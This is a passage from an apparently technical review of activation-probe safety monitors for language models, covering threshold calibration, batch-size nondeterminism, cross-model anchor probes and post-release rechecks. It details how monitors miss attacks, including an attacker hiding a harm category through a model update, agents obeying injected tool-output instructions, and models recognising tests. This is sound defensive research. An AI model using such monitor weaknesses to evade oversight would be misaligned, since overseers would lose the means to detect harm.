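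Agents add a further difficulty because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, therefore counted false alarms per task, with ten attempts at each. The probes had to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. At a threshold set for 5%, one probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. The test was small, but it shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect much at a chosen threshold.

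Gao also calculates how many harmless cases it takes to set a threshold with any confidence. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most α, one needs at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent cases. That is 59 for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as separate cases. One of Gao's own datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% threshold, so the monitor could not be given one.

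### When only the arithmetic changes

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce slightly different activations. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together (the batch size), which varies with demand.

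*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested how much this affects probes. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats. It trained 768 probes, each under one configuration, to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then tested them under the others. The table shows how often a probe's decision changed between two runs, depending on which token it read.

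| Token the probe reads | All cases | Both runs wrote the same tokens | The runs wrote different tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Rounding almost never changes a decision about the prompt. But when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the text and the activations the probe reads differ too. When only the batch size was changed, a quarter of the runs in the coarser 16-bit format had diverged by the 20th token, while none of 201,960 decisions changed in the 32-bit format.

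Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy because new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancel out. But the individual decision matters more than overall accuracy to someone whose account a monitor can suspend. Khatri advises developers to count changed decisions, and either to use software that gives the same results at every batch size or to run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

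These rates may be higher in a real safety monitor. Production systems use larger batches, and attacks are harder to tell from harmless requests than spam is from ordinary messages, so more scores are likely to lie close to the threshold. The readings were useless in one configuration, Gemma in the finer 16-bit format, because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold.

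### Probes that compare prompts with anchors

A provider that replaces a model with an unrelated one normally has to train its probes again, since the two models use different directions for the same property. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each activation through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They use 300 or 600 anchors and run the same ones through every model. For each input x, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), and calculate its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor a:

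r(x, a) = arccos[ g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ]

The probe receives only this list of angles, which is the same length for every model.

Suppose an input has the activation (3, 4) in one model, and two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input makes angles of 53° and 37° with the anchors. A second model has the same arrangement rotated 90° counterclockwise, with the input at (−4, 3) and the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe trained on the first model's activations would give wrong results on the second's, but the angles are unchanged. Real models don't differ by a simple rotation, so the method works only to the extent that the models arrange inputs in similar ways.

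To test this, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others. When they could choose between probes from several models, they used the probe that had transferred best to the others in that group. The table gives the AUROC for five of their tests.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
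|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat prompts) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

They report the share of the advantage over guessing that remains after the move. For maths, this is (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. It averaged 85% for unsafe replies, 91% for correct answers and 99% for predicting which answer the model would choose. When ordinary probes were moved between two models with equally long activation vectors, they did no better than chance.

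The method can also fail without warning. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes for maths scored 0.52 to 0.53, although a probe trained on that model reached nearly 0.79. The model contained the information, but in a form the transferred probes couldn't use. Detecting this failure required labelled examples from the new model, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

Anchor probes also lost less AUROC than ordinary probes when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned a model. But AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold still works, and moving probes between models caused larger losses when Bakker and Louizos allowed only 10% false alarms. A provider using an anchor probe may not have to retrain it, but would still have to set a new threshold.

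### What to recheck after each release

The quickest check is to run stored harmless prompts through the new version, with the formatting and number format that users will get, and count the false alarms at the threshold in use. The set should include recent prompts from real users, because a threshold that works on old prompts can raise too many false alarms on current ones.

To check whether the probe still catches attacks, the provider must test it on labelled harmful prompts, because harmless prompts can't reveal missed attacks. The test must include every kind of harm the monitor is supposed to detect, with results reported separately for each. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and tried to hide one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attacker succeeded in three of five attempts without setting off either the AUROC check or the check on harmless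 prompts. A set of labelled harmful prompts exposed all three successful attempts, though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

Prompts that only sound harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", help show whether the probe still responds to the same thing after a model update. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged more than twice as many prompts that only sounded harmful. An alarm was therefore weaker evidence of harm than before, even though the probe's overall error rate had barely changed.

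If a monitor reads generated text, the provider also has to compare the monitor's decisions across batch sizes, and repeat this whenever the hardware or software changes. If the provider says the model uses the signal, it has to repeat the interventions on the new version. Subtracting a direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise a test, but a later model could encode the same information along that direction and rely on something else to recognise tests.
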